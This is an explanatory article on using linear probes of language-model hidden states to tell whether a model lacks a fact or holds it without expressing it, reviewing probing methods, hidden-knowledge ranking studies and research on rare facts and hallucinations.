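# When Internal Probes Also Fail: Evidence That a Language Model Lacks the Knowledge

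## What internal probes measure and what their failure can show

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It answers factual questions fluently whether or not training has supplied the answer, and some of its answers are false. When an answer is false, the model may still have the fact stored in its parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) but fail to express it. The other possibility is absent knowledge, where the model has no correct answer to express because training never stored the fact or the model never worked the answer out.

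A wrong reply alone rarely shows whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but fails to give it, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes while producing the reply. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers while the model stays unchanged. If a probe finds the right answer inside a model that has just given a wrong one, the model contained the fact. If the probe fails too, the knowledge may be absent, or the probe may have missed it.

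### From question to answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention copies information between positions in the text, and a component called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, both components add their output to the vector they receive and do not overwrite it:

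h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector h for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

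In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced part of how two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model answer questions about named things. Early attention components gather a name into the hidden state of its last token. Later ones extract the requested attribute and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites earlier work in which intermediate hidden states, decoded with the model's own output matrix, already resembled predictions of the next token. An answer can therefore be detectable inside the model before any of it appears in the text.

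A model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought or thinking. Each step becomes input to later passes. Without these steps, the model must compute the start of its answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the problems it can solve.

### Training and scoring a probe

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a typical recipe. They took 2,000 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and paired each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They ran every question-and-answer pair through a language model, saved the hidden states, and labelled them "correct" or "incorrect". They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

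p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the states labelled correct and low for the others. Researchers call this a linear probe because the rule is a weighted sum. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer, kept the layer whose probe did best on a small development set, and tested it on about 1,700 other questions. They also removed overlaps between training and test facts, because the probe might otherwise have learned the facts itself. For marriages, for instance, no one who was the subject of a training question could be the answer to a test question.

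Two useful precautions are holding out whole questions and comparing the probe with a simple baseline, since a probe that cannot beat the baseline has found little of interest. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes linear probes on an AI agent's hidden states that were tested on tasks kept out of training and compared with a predictor that used only three measures of run length.

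The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, which can only be interpreted against a chance level. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. Guessing gives 50% when there are two equally common labels, but only about 2% when there are about fifty candidate answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports an accuracy of 73.9% as 37 times chance. Accuracy can also mislead when the labels are unbalanced. If a model gets 80% of its questions wrong, a probe that always outputs "wrong" is 80% accurate, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

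The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative case. Guessing yields 0.5 however unbalanced the labels are, and perfect separation yields 1. However, Gekhman and colleagues point out that AUROC usually pools cases from a whole dataset, so a probe could score well by telling easy questions from hard ones while being poor at choosing between two answers to the same question. Their ranking score, K, compares answers within each question for that reason.

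### Truth, correctness and familiarity

Probes that papers report as "a probe for hallucination" may measure quite different things. A truth probe classifies a given statement or candidate answer as true or false. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is or will be right. A familiarity probe detects whether the model has stored much about the subject of the question.

Probes for familiarity are especially easy to misread, because they can succeed when knowledge is absent. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active directions, they found directions that responded almost only to unknown entities.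 One of them responded to "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist, and to a film called "20 Angry Men". When they strengthened this direction in the chat version of the smaller model, the model declined to answer nearly every one of their test questions. A classifier reading this direction would be very good at predicting false answers about Wilson Brown, even though there is no right answer about him hidden in the model.

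A correctness probe can also end up detecting whether the model knows the answer, rather than which answer is correct. This may happen when the probe is trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, because most of the right ones will come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it does not. Gekhman and colleagues raise this risk, though they did not test how large it is, and they trained their probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a deliberately sampled wrong one. A model can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, and they also note that a probe can classify single statements well by detecting the model's uncertainty.

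So a correctness probe can score high even when the model lacks the knowledge. A low score suggests that the hidden state contains no readable sign that the answer is bad, whether or not the model knows the relevant facts.

### Four combinations of output and probe

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model who built the organ in the church at Tennevik. The true answer is Arne Solli, and the tempting wrong one is Peter Holm. The researcher records the model's answer and separately uses a truth probe to score both names.

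| Model's output | Truth probe | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Solli (right) | Scores Solli higher | The model holds the fact and expresses it |
| Solli (right) | Scores Holm higher | The probe missed a fact the model holds, or the output was a lucky guess |
| Holm (wrong) | Scores Solli higher | The fact reached the hidden state but not the output |
| Holm (wrong) | Scores Holm higher | The fact is absent, or it is present and the probe missed it |

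With only two names, random guessing would succeed half the time, so the table is evidence about a model only if it covers many questions or includes many wrong candidates for each question.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of the trials where the model had output the wrong candidate. Missing knowledge cannot explain the errors where the probe succeeded. It can explain cases where the output and the probe both fail, but a bad probe would produce the same pattern, so it is hard to tell how many of those cases it does explain.

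When a model answers correctly but the probe fails, the probe has missed a fact the model had, unless the answer was a lucky guess. The frequency of these cases gives a rough estimate of how often the probe misses knowledge the model has. This estimate is probably too low for facts the model fails to output, because those should be harder to detect than facts it is about to output.

### Why a failed probe is weaker evidence

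If a linear probe picks out correct answers on questions it never saw in training, at least one simple rule can extract them from the hidden state. A failed probe shows only that one such rule, trained on one set of labels, did not work at one layer and one token position. Belinkov documents that researchers in some early probing studies nevertheless took low accuracy to mean that the information was missing. Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing.

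Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply mathematics for the point. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. In classical information theory the message carries full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, yet an eavesdropper with ordinary means can use none of it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average error (measured as log loss) that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y blind, and H_V(Y|X) for the lowest it achieves after seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

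I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For a truth probe, X is the hidden state, Y is the label "true" or "false", and V is the set of linear classifiers. A failed probe is evidence that I_V is near zero for that V. A larger family that includes the linear classifiers can never do worse in principle and may do far better. Computation can also create usable information, as decryption does, so information that is hard to read at an early layer may be easy to read at a later one. A probe at the wrong layer can miss it.

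The most powerful probe available is not necessarily the best choice. A hidden state that encodes "17 × 24" already determines the product, so a strong enough probe could do the multiplication itself. Its success would not show whether the model had done it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of false success. They trained probes to assign words one of 45 part-of-speech labels using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one of those labels at random and trained the probes again. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. The linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was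 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the test's premise that random labels leave nothing in the representation for a probe to exploit. Belinkov adds that the test suits properties of single words but is less clear for properties of whole sentences, which include truth. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still adapted the test, shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning to check that its probes were not just reading off the position. Probes with real labels beat those with shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

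The choice of probe therefore depends on the claim. A simple probe gives more convincing evidence that a model has encoded something, because it has less capacity to learn the task itself, but weaker evidence that the information is absent. Belinkov reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds, which seems right for negative claims if there is enough data. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), larger probes need more training examples, and a probe trained on too few fails for reasons unrelated to the model.

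Probes can also fail because of more ordinary mistakes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), probes could not locate the step where a chain of reasoning went wrong, though the paper grants that the hidden states "may still carry" this information. In about half of the reasoning traces, the position read for the final step was actually in an earlier step. The labels may also have been noisy because they came from small numbers of repeated runs.

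Even a perfect probe could still miss a fact that the model has stored, because facts are in the parameters and a hidden state contains only what a particular prompt has retrieved from them. If the question about Tennevik did not trigger retrieval, the probe would find nothing in the resulting hidden state. Gekhman and colleagues showed the model the candidate answer, which gives it a chance to recognise a fact it did not retrieve, a chance it doesn't get when the probe reads only the question.

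### What makes a failure informative

The most basic check is to run the same probe on facts the model knows. If the probe separates true from false answers about organ builders the model names correctly, but performs at chance on those the model gets wrong, a broken probe is no longer a good explanation for the failure. The known and unknown facts should involve the same relation and use the same wording, because a probe can also fail on inputs unlike its training data.

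If a network lacks the information a linear probe is looking for, richer probes should fail to find it too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a check of this on networks trained for formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets. In networks supervised on size, linear probes scored 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers, and a nonlinear probe did slightly worse, at 0.525 and 0.517. In a transformer supervised on content, the linear and nonlinear probes reached 0.961 and 0.969. Because the nonlinear probe could find this kind of information in the transformer, its failure in the other networks is some evidence that they lack it, although a probe that wasn't tried might still succeed.

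The remaining evidence that the model lacks a fact has to come from outside its hidden states. If a fact appears nowhere in the training text, or in only one document out of billions, the model probably never stored it, and a probe would be expected to fail. The model's behaviour can also be evidence, if it still fails when the question is reworded, when it can answer many times, or when it only has to recognise the right name in a list. When a probe fails on a fact that the training text repeats thousands of times, the first thing to suspect is a fault in the probe.

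## Probes that rank the correct answer against wrong ones

A probe that chooses between only two names, as in the Tennevik example, will be right half the time by luck. Gekhman and colleagues made a lucky success much less likely by having their probe rank the correct answer against every wrong answer the model had given in about 1,000 attempts. They designed the study to show that models hold facts they fail to express, and their results support that. But for more than half of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, and on most of those the probe did not pick it out either. The questions where both failed are the most likely cases of missing knowledge in their data.

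### Questions, candidates and scores

The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers chose questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels because these usually have one right answer that is hard to guess. A spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas there are only about 200 capital cities. The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

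Each model first answered the question greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. It then answered the same question 1,000 more times, sampling each token according to its probability. Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another family, marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the dataset's answer. On 64% of questions, the dataset's answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

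They then needed a measure of how well a given score separates the right candidates from the wrong ones. Let A be the set of correct candidates for a question q, W the set of wrong ones, and S(q, a) the score given to candidate a. Then

K = (number of pairs with a in A, w in W and S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

K is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, and a tie counts as a failure. Scores assigned at random would give a K of about 0.5. The stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise. In the full definition, K also averages over different wordings of the question, but the researchers used one wording per question to save computation.

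The researchers computed K for three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and one internal score, which is the output of the linear probe. The simplest external score, P(a|q), is the probability that the model writes answer a when asked question q, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second adjusts P(a|q) for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the reply "correct".

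### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave these scores to six candidates:

| Candidate | Correct? | P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
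| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. Under P(a|q), "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none of them, so K is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K and K\* are both 1.

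The probe's ranking is perfect, but all its scores are below 0.5. Used as a classifier with the usual cut-off, it would have rejected every candidate, including the two correct ones. "Volvo" also scores only 0.015 above "BMW Group", so a slightly lower score for "Volvo" would have changed K\* from 1 to 0.

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but it did write "Volvo", which the judge accepted. This question is therefore not among those where every sample was wrong.

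### The probe's advantage

The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every combination of model and relation. The best external score was P(True) in every case, and the probe's K was higher by an average of 40% (57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama). These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%. Llama's gap is small mainly because Llama was good at judging whether a given candidate was correct. Its probe beat the other two external scores by much more.

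This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the answers that the tested output scores miss. But the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the researchers could try only three. A relative gap also gives no information about facts that neither kind of score can detect.

### Questions on which both failed

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the correct answer first on some of these, and these hidden cases made up 9% of all questions. It failed to do so on the other 84% of them, or about 47% of all questions. Under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the dataset's answer a probability below 0.01, the hidden cases fell to 7.2% of all questions.

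Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method would pick a correct answer, which allows a similar calculation for each model. The last two rows below are calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Share of questions (%) | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer is correct | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Probe picks a correct answer from the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
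| Probe picks a correct answer when the dataset's answer is supplied | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| At least one sample is correct | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| No sample is correct | 55.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 55.7 |
| No sample is correct and the probe misses too | at least 46.7 | at least 49.2 | at least 46.3 | at least 47.4 |

The researchers describe the fourth row as the accuracy of an oracle, an imaginary judge that always recognises a correct answer if the model has sampled one. The last row gives minimums because supplying the dataset's answer can also help on questions where the model had already sampled a correct answer in different words. Supplying it raised the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points on average, and using that figure instead of the 9% quoted above would hardly change the estimate of joint failure.

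Gemma had the largest gap in K, but its probe had the smallest gain from being given the correct answer, 3.9 points. Its joint failures make up at least 92% of the questions it never answered correctly, against 84% for Llama and 81% for Mistral. A large gap in K therefore does not mean that most of the correct answers a model never gives are hidden inside it.

The probe chose a wrong answer on 68% of questions, even though the list always included a correct one. The model had sampled a correct answer at least once on some of these questions, which make up about 21% of the total, and never on the remaining 47%. It may lack some of the facts in the first group too, since a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts could be a guess. The share of facts the model lacks could therefore be higher than 47%.

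It also counts replies that state nothing false. The prompt for Llama and Mistral urged the model to try its best but told it to write "None" if it could not answer. Under the judge's rules for marriage questions, any reply that did not name a person counted as incorrect, so "None" would have been marked incorrect, just as an invented husband would.

### Missing first place is not the same as chance

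The probe may still have ranked the correct answer above most wrong ones on those 47% of questions. When the dataset's answer is the only correct candidate, K\* is 1 only if the probe ranks that answer first. If the probe ranks it below only one of 220 wrong answers, K is 219/220, or 0.995, but K\* is 0.

A list of that length is realistic, since the published counts for marriage questions work out to roughly 220 different answers per question and model. A random ranking would put the correct answer first about once in 221 tries, but the probe did so on 9 of the 56 questions the model never answered correctly (about 16%). That is far too often to be luck, so the model's hidden states contain information about at least some of the facts it never produced.

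An appendix to the study gives a formula for the chance that a correct answer scores higher than every wrong answer sampled. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so a correct answer that wins each one with probability K beats n wrong answers with probability Kⁿ. With K at 0.99 and 220 wrong answers, the chance is only about 11%. Real comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same correct answer's score, but the calculation shows that a probe could capture a lot of information about a fact and still fail K\*.

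A model can even rank a wrong answer first and have a higher K than a model that ranks a correct one first. In the appendix's example, one model orders two correct and three wrong answers as correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct. Another orders them as wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong. By the definition of K, the first scores 3/6 and the second 4/6. (The appendix divides by ten because it also counts pairs of two correct or two wrong answers.) Only the first model would give a correct answer, although the second better separates correct answers from wrong ones overall.

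To judge whether the knowledge is absent, we would want the distribution of K on the joint failures alone. The published averages of K pool all the questions for a relation, including those the model answers easily. In one appendix comparison that uses only the sampled answers, the researchers set K to 0 whenever no sample was correct. Those zeros aren't evidence of a failed ranking, because there was no correct answer to rank.

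Even a high K would not prove that the model had stored the fact. Suppose a model knows that a singer is Norwegian but nothing about her marriage. A probe of its hidden states might give Norwegian names higher scores, and so rank her husband above 90% of the candidates based only on her nationality.

A low K is also ambiguous. If the model learned a false association in training, the wrong answer may look as true internally as a correct one would. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites 2025 work that found that when models retrieved incorrect knowledge, their internal states were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. In such a case, the model may still lack the correct fact, but it has a false one in its place.

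### How the design could hide a fact

Gekhman and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, such as "BMW", as the wrong answers, because randomly chosen companies would have been easy to rank below Volvo. This choice makes a probe's success more convincing, but it also makes a failure weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. On the questions the model never answered correctly, it had written every wrong candidate but never the correct answer. A probe that responded even partly to how likely the model was to write an answer would therefore tend to rank the correct one low. Ranking the correct answer against names of the same kind that the model had also never written would be one way to check for this.

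The training data may have encouraged this tendency. The researchers trained the probe only on questions whose greedy answer was correct, because they thought a model's hidden states were unlikely to distinguish right from wrong answers to a question it could not answer. The greedy answer was the correct example in every training pair, so the probe could have learned to recognise greedy answers rather than correct ones. On questions the model gets wrong, this would lead the probe to the wrong answer. The probe can't have learned only this, since it picked correct answers more often than P(a|q) did (23.7% against 22.3%), but it may have partly relied on it.

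There is also a distribution shift between the training and test questions. The probe was trained on questions that the model answered correctly, but the model's greedy answers to the test questions were correct only 21.2% of the time. Adding training questions that the model could not answer might not have helped, because the probe could then have learned to detect only whether the model knows the answer, a risk described earlier.

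Some simpler explanations for the misses look less likely. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference, so the probe probably did not fail for lack of examples. Training a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions, as did asking the model to verify a candidate instead of presenting it as the model's own answer, as the main method did. In the three smaller models, scores improved through the early layers and mostly levelled off in the final two-thirds of the network, so an unlucky choice of layer is also an unlikely explanation.

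However, all of these variants were linear. The researchers trained larger, nonlinear classifiers only on the words of the question and answer or on the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. These classifiers were a control to check that the training facts did not reveal the test answers, and all stayed within one percentage point of 50% accuracy on new questions. A linear probe on the hidden states of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reached 64.0% on the same balanced test. The hidden states clearly contained useful information, but the probe had classified 99.9% of its training examples correctly, so much of what it learned did not apply to new facts. The researchers think their probe gives a lower bound on the models' internal knowledge.

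Mistakes by the judge could shift the totals in either direction. If it wrongly accepted one of the 1,000 answers to a question, that question would drop out of the group with no correct samples. If it wrongly rejected a correct answer that the probe had ranked first, the probe's success would count as a failure. The researchers checked 1,080 of the judge's verdicts by hand and estimated that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the relation.

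Their evidence about wrongly rejected answers is weaker. For marriages, they checked 135 of the roughly 311,000 answers the judge had rejected and found no errors. By the usual statistical rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 2%, which would mean more than 6,000 missed correct answers, compared with about 3,400 found. The real rate is probably much lower, because most rejected answers presumably name a different person. Still, a single wrong label can change K\*, so its totals are less reliable than those for K.

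### Larger models and better use of the output

Gekhman and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Qwen3-32B, sampling only 200 answers per question to save computation. The probe again beat every external score on all four relations, with an average gap in K of 12.5%, close to Llama's 14%. One model is too few to show whether the gap shrinks with size. Using fewer samples also complicates the comparison, because there are fewer wrong answers that the correct one must outrank. None of the four models is close to the strongest ones of 2026, which may have stored many facts that these lack, so the 47% is not an estimate for current systems.

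A later study, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), raises the possibility that some apparently hidden knowledge is already in the output. It tested whether models of up to 8 billion parameters could tell if a conclusion followed from a set of premises. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no", before conversion to probabilities, achieved 0.887 without a probe. The scores were biased towards "yes", and moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only about 0.01.

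This criticism is weaker for the factual questions, because K depends only on the order of the candidates and a constant bias towards "correct" would not change it. Gekhman and colleagues also computed P(True) from the scores for only two replies, which gives the same ranking as the difference that Villuri and colleagues used, and their probe still did better. Their external scores could still be too low, because they used only one prompt for P(True), with the letters A and B standing for "correct" and "incorrect". In the logic task, a 4-billion-parameter model told to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones ranked them almost exactly backwards in one version of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.03. A better prompt might therefore have reduced the 40% gap, but it would not have helped the probe on the questions where both failed.

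Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which both the probe and the output failed. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. For paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the output scores and 0.581 for the probe, both close to guessing. On an easier version with paths of two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704. The easier version is a useful control because it shows that the probe could detect a partly computed answer on this kind of problem, which makes it more likely that the model had not worked out the longer paths. The paper calls the joint failure "absence" in some places and "undetected" in others. "Undetected" is safer, because the probes were all linear and a different kind might still have found an answer.

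## Rare facts: training exposure, accuracy and hidden states

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, so researchers also look at how often the training text stated that fact. If accuracy falls as facts become rarer, and harder questions do not explain the fall, some of the errors probably come from missing knowledge.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this on models whose training text is public. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Counts of documents that mention only Dante or only Florence predicted accuracy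 less well, and they stopped predicting it when the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. This suggests that a model has to be trained on text about the fact, not just text about the person.

Human raters who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for 100 questions in each frequency band (about 30% of the text). Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions with few, because the original model already answered those badly.

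The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A question counted as having ten relevant documents might therefore have had only about three that contained enough information to answer it.

Most developers do not publish their training text, so later studies estimated exposure from popularity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, and used an entity's popularity to approximate how often web pages discuss it. Models were unreliable on the less popular entities. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided films, books, academic work and general Wikipedia subjects by popularity into "head", "torso" and "tail" groups,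 each with a third of the total popularity. Because a few subjects attract most of the attention, the tail contained over 99.9% of the films.

Sun and colleagues wrote 18,171 questions and told the models to reply "unsure" if they were not confident:

| Model and result (%) | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, correct | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |
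| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both knew less about rare subjects than about common ones, but GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about the rare ones because it replied "unsure" more often, while Llama 2 gave more. A model that lacks the knowledge gives a false answer only if it answers anyway, so the number of false answers on rare subjects partly measures the model's willingness to answer.

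### Newer models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on questions such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. The "probes" in the title are these test questions, not classifiers. The original 1,400 questions covered seven tiers of difficulty, and 1,311 remained after Li removed ambiguous ones. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones. Li attributes this to the limited amount of factual information a parameter can store.

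GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% on the second-hardest tier. On the hardest tier, the typical model scored about 8% and the best scored 22–28%, partly by guessing. However, Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, so accuracy was bound to fall from one tier to the next, and that fall alone is not evidence that exposure matters.

Li's comparison with Wikipedia traffic is more useful, because page views do not depend on the models. Across 78 questions with the necessary data, page views correlated at 0.774 with the share of models that answered correctly. Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of questions about names right and 47% of questions about founding years. For subjects with articles in five or fewer editions, the figures were 30% and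 26%. A popular subject can still have rare facts, since a page about a famous bridge always names the bridge but often leaves out when it opened.

Li counts "I don't know" as a failure. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge. Letting models think before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models and all tiers. It helped most on medium-hard tiers and did not help on the hardest. One would expect this pattern if thinking helps a model retrieve stored facts and most of the hardest facts were never stored.

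*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected. Each question has at least two answers supported by reliable sources. For instance, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Of the 32 models tested, the open model Kimi K3 did best. It gave every documented answer on 52.4% of questions, only some of them on 45.3%, and either no documented answer or an incorrect one on 2.4%. In the Qwen3.5 family, this last figure fell from 81.4% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

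These low failure rates do not show that large models know facts that are almost absent from the web. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if an independent source such as Wikipedia supported each answer, and Mother Teresa is well known. A page can be rare in the filtered-out text even if the same fact appears often elsewhere.

The missing second answers are more informative about exposure. Because most developers do not disclose their training data, Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each answer in their own collection. When support for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher, the rate of complete responses was 15.1 points higher. But enabling reasoning also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete responses by 14 points, so the model must have stored many of the answers it had left out.

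The effect of popularity varies by model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts entities into three popularity groups by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of reference facts it produces, rose from 0.34 for the least popular group to 0.472 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09. GPT-5.4's precision, the share of its statements that are correct, was highest for the least popular group, at 0.69 against 0.622.

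Accuracy on rare facts is therefore a poor measure of what a model has stored, and behavioural tests suggest that frontier models have stored most rare Wikipedia facts. Additional training can also improve accuracy without changing the model's size. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), it raised PopQA accuracy on the least popular quarter of entities by an average of 7 points across six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the errors it corrected may have been recall failures, but the training rewarded associations that a text corpus supported, so it could also have taught the models new facts.

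### Errors tied to the subject and errors that are not

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of missing knowledge in Llama-3-8B's computation. They gave the model 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and recorded its most probable answer to each. They marked each answer right or wrong, then tested how much it depended on the person's name.

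To do this, they ran the prompt again but blocked attention to the name, so that later positions in the text could no longer read information from it. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before the change, P, with those after it, Q. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If M is the average of P and Q, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over all possible tokens. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. As an invented example, suppose only two tokens are possible. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.53. A change from 50% and 50% to 40% and 60% gives only about 0.007.

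Cheang and colleagues used the average of this divergence over all correct answers as a threshold. They called wrong answers above the threshold associated hallucinations and the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be a typical associated hallucination, because the model has learned a strong link between the two. If the model knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, her name probably had little influence on the answer.

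| Llama-3-8B | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of all responses | 28.5% | 11.4% | 60.0% |
| Share for the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC for telling the errors from correct answers | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |

Popularity here means average monthly Wikipedia page views, grouped into three bins. Unassociated errors made up 84% of errors overall, about 99% for the least popular people and 71% for the most popular. A second model, Mistral-7B, split similarly, with 3,354 correct answers, 1,284 associated errors and 7,655 unassociated errors.

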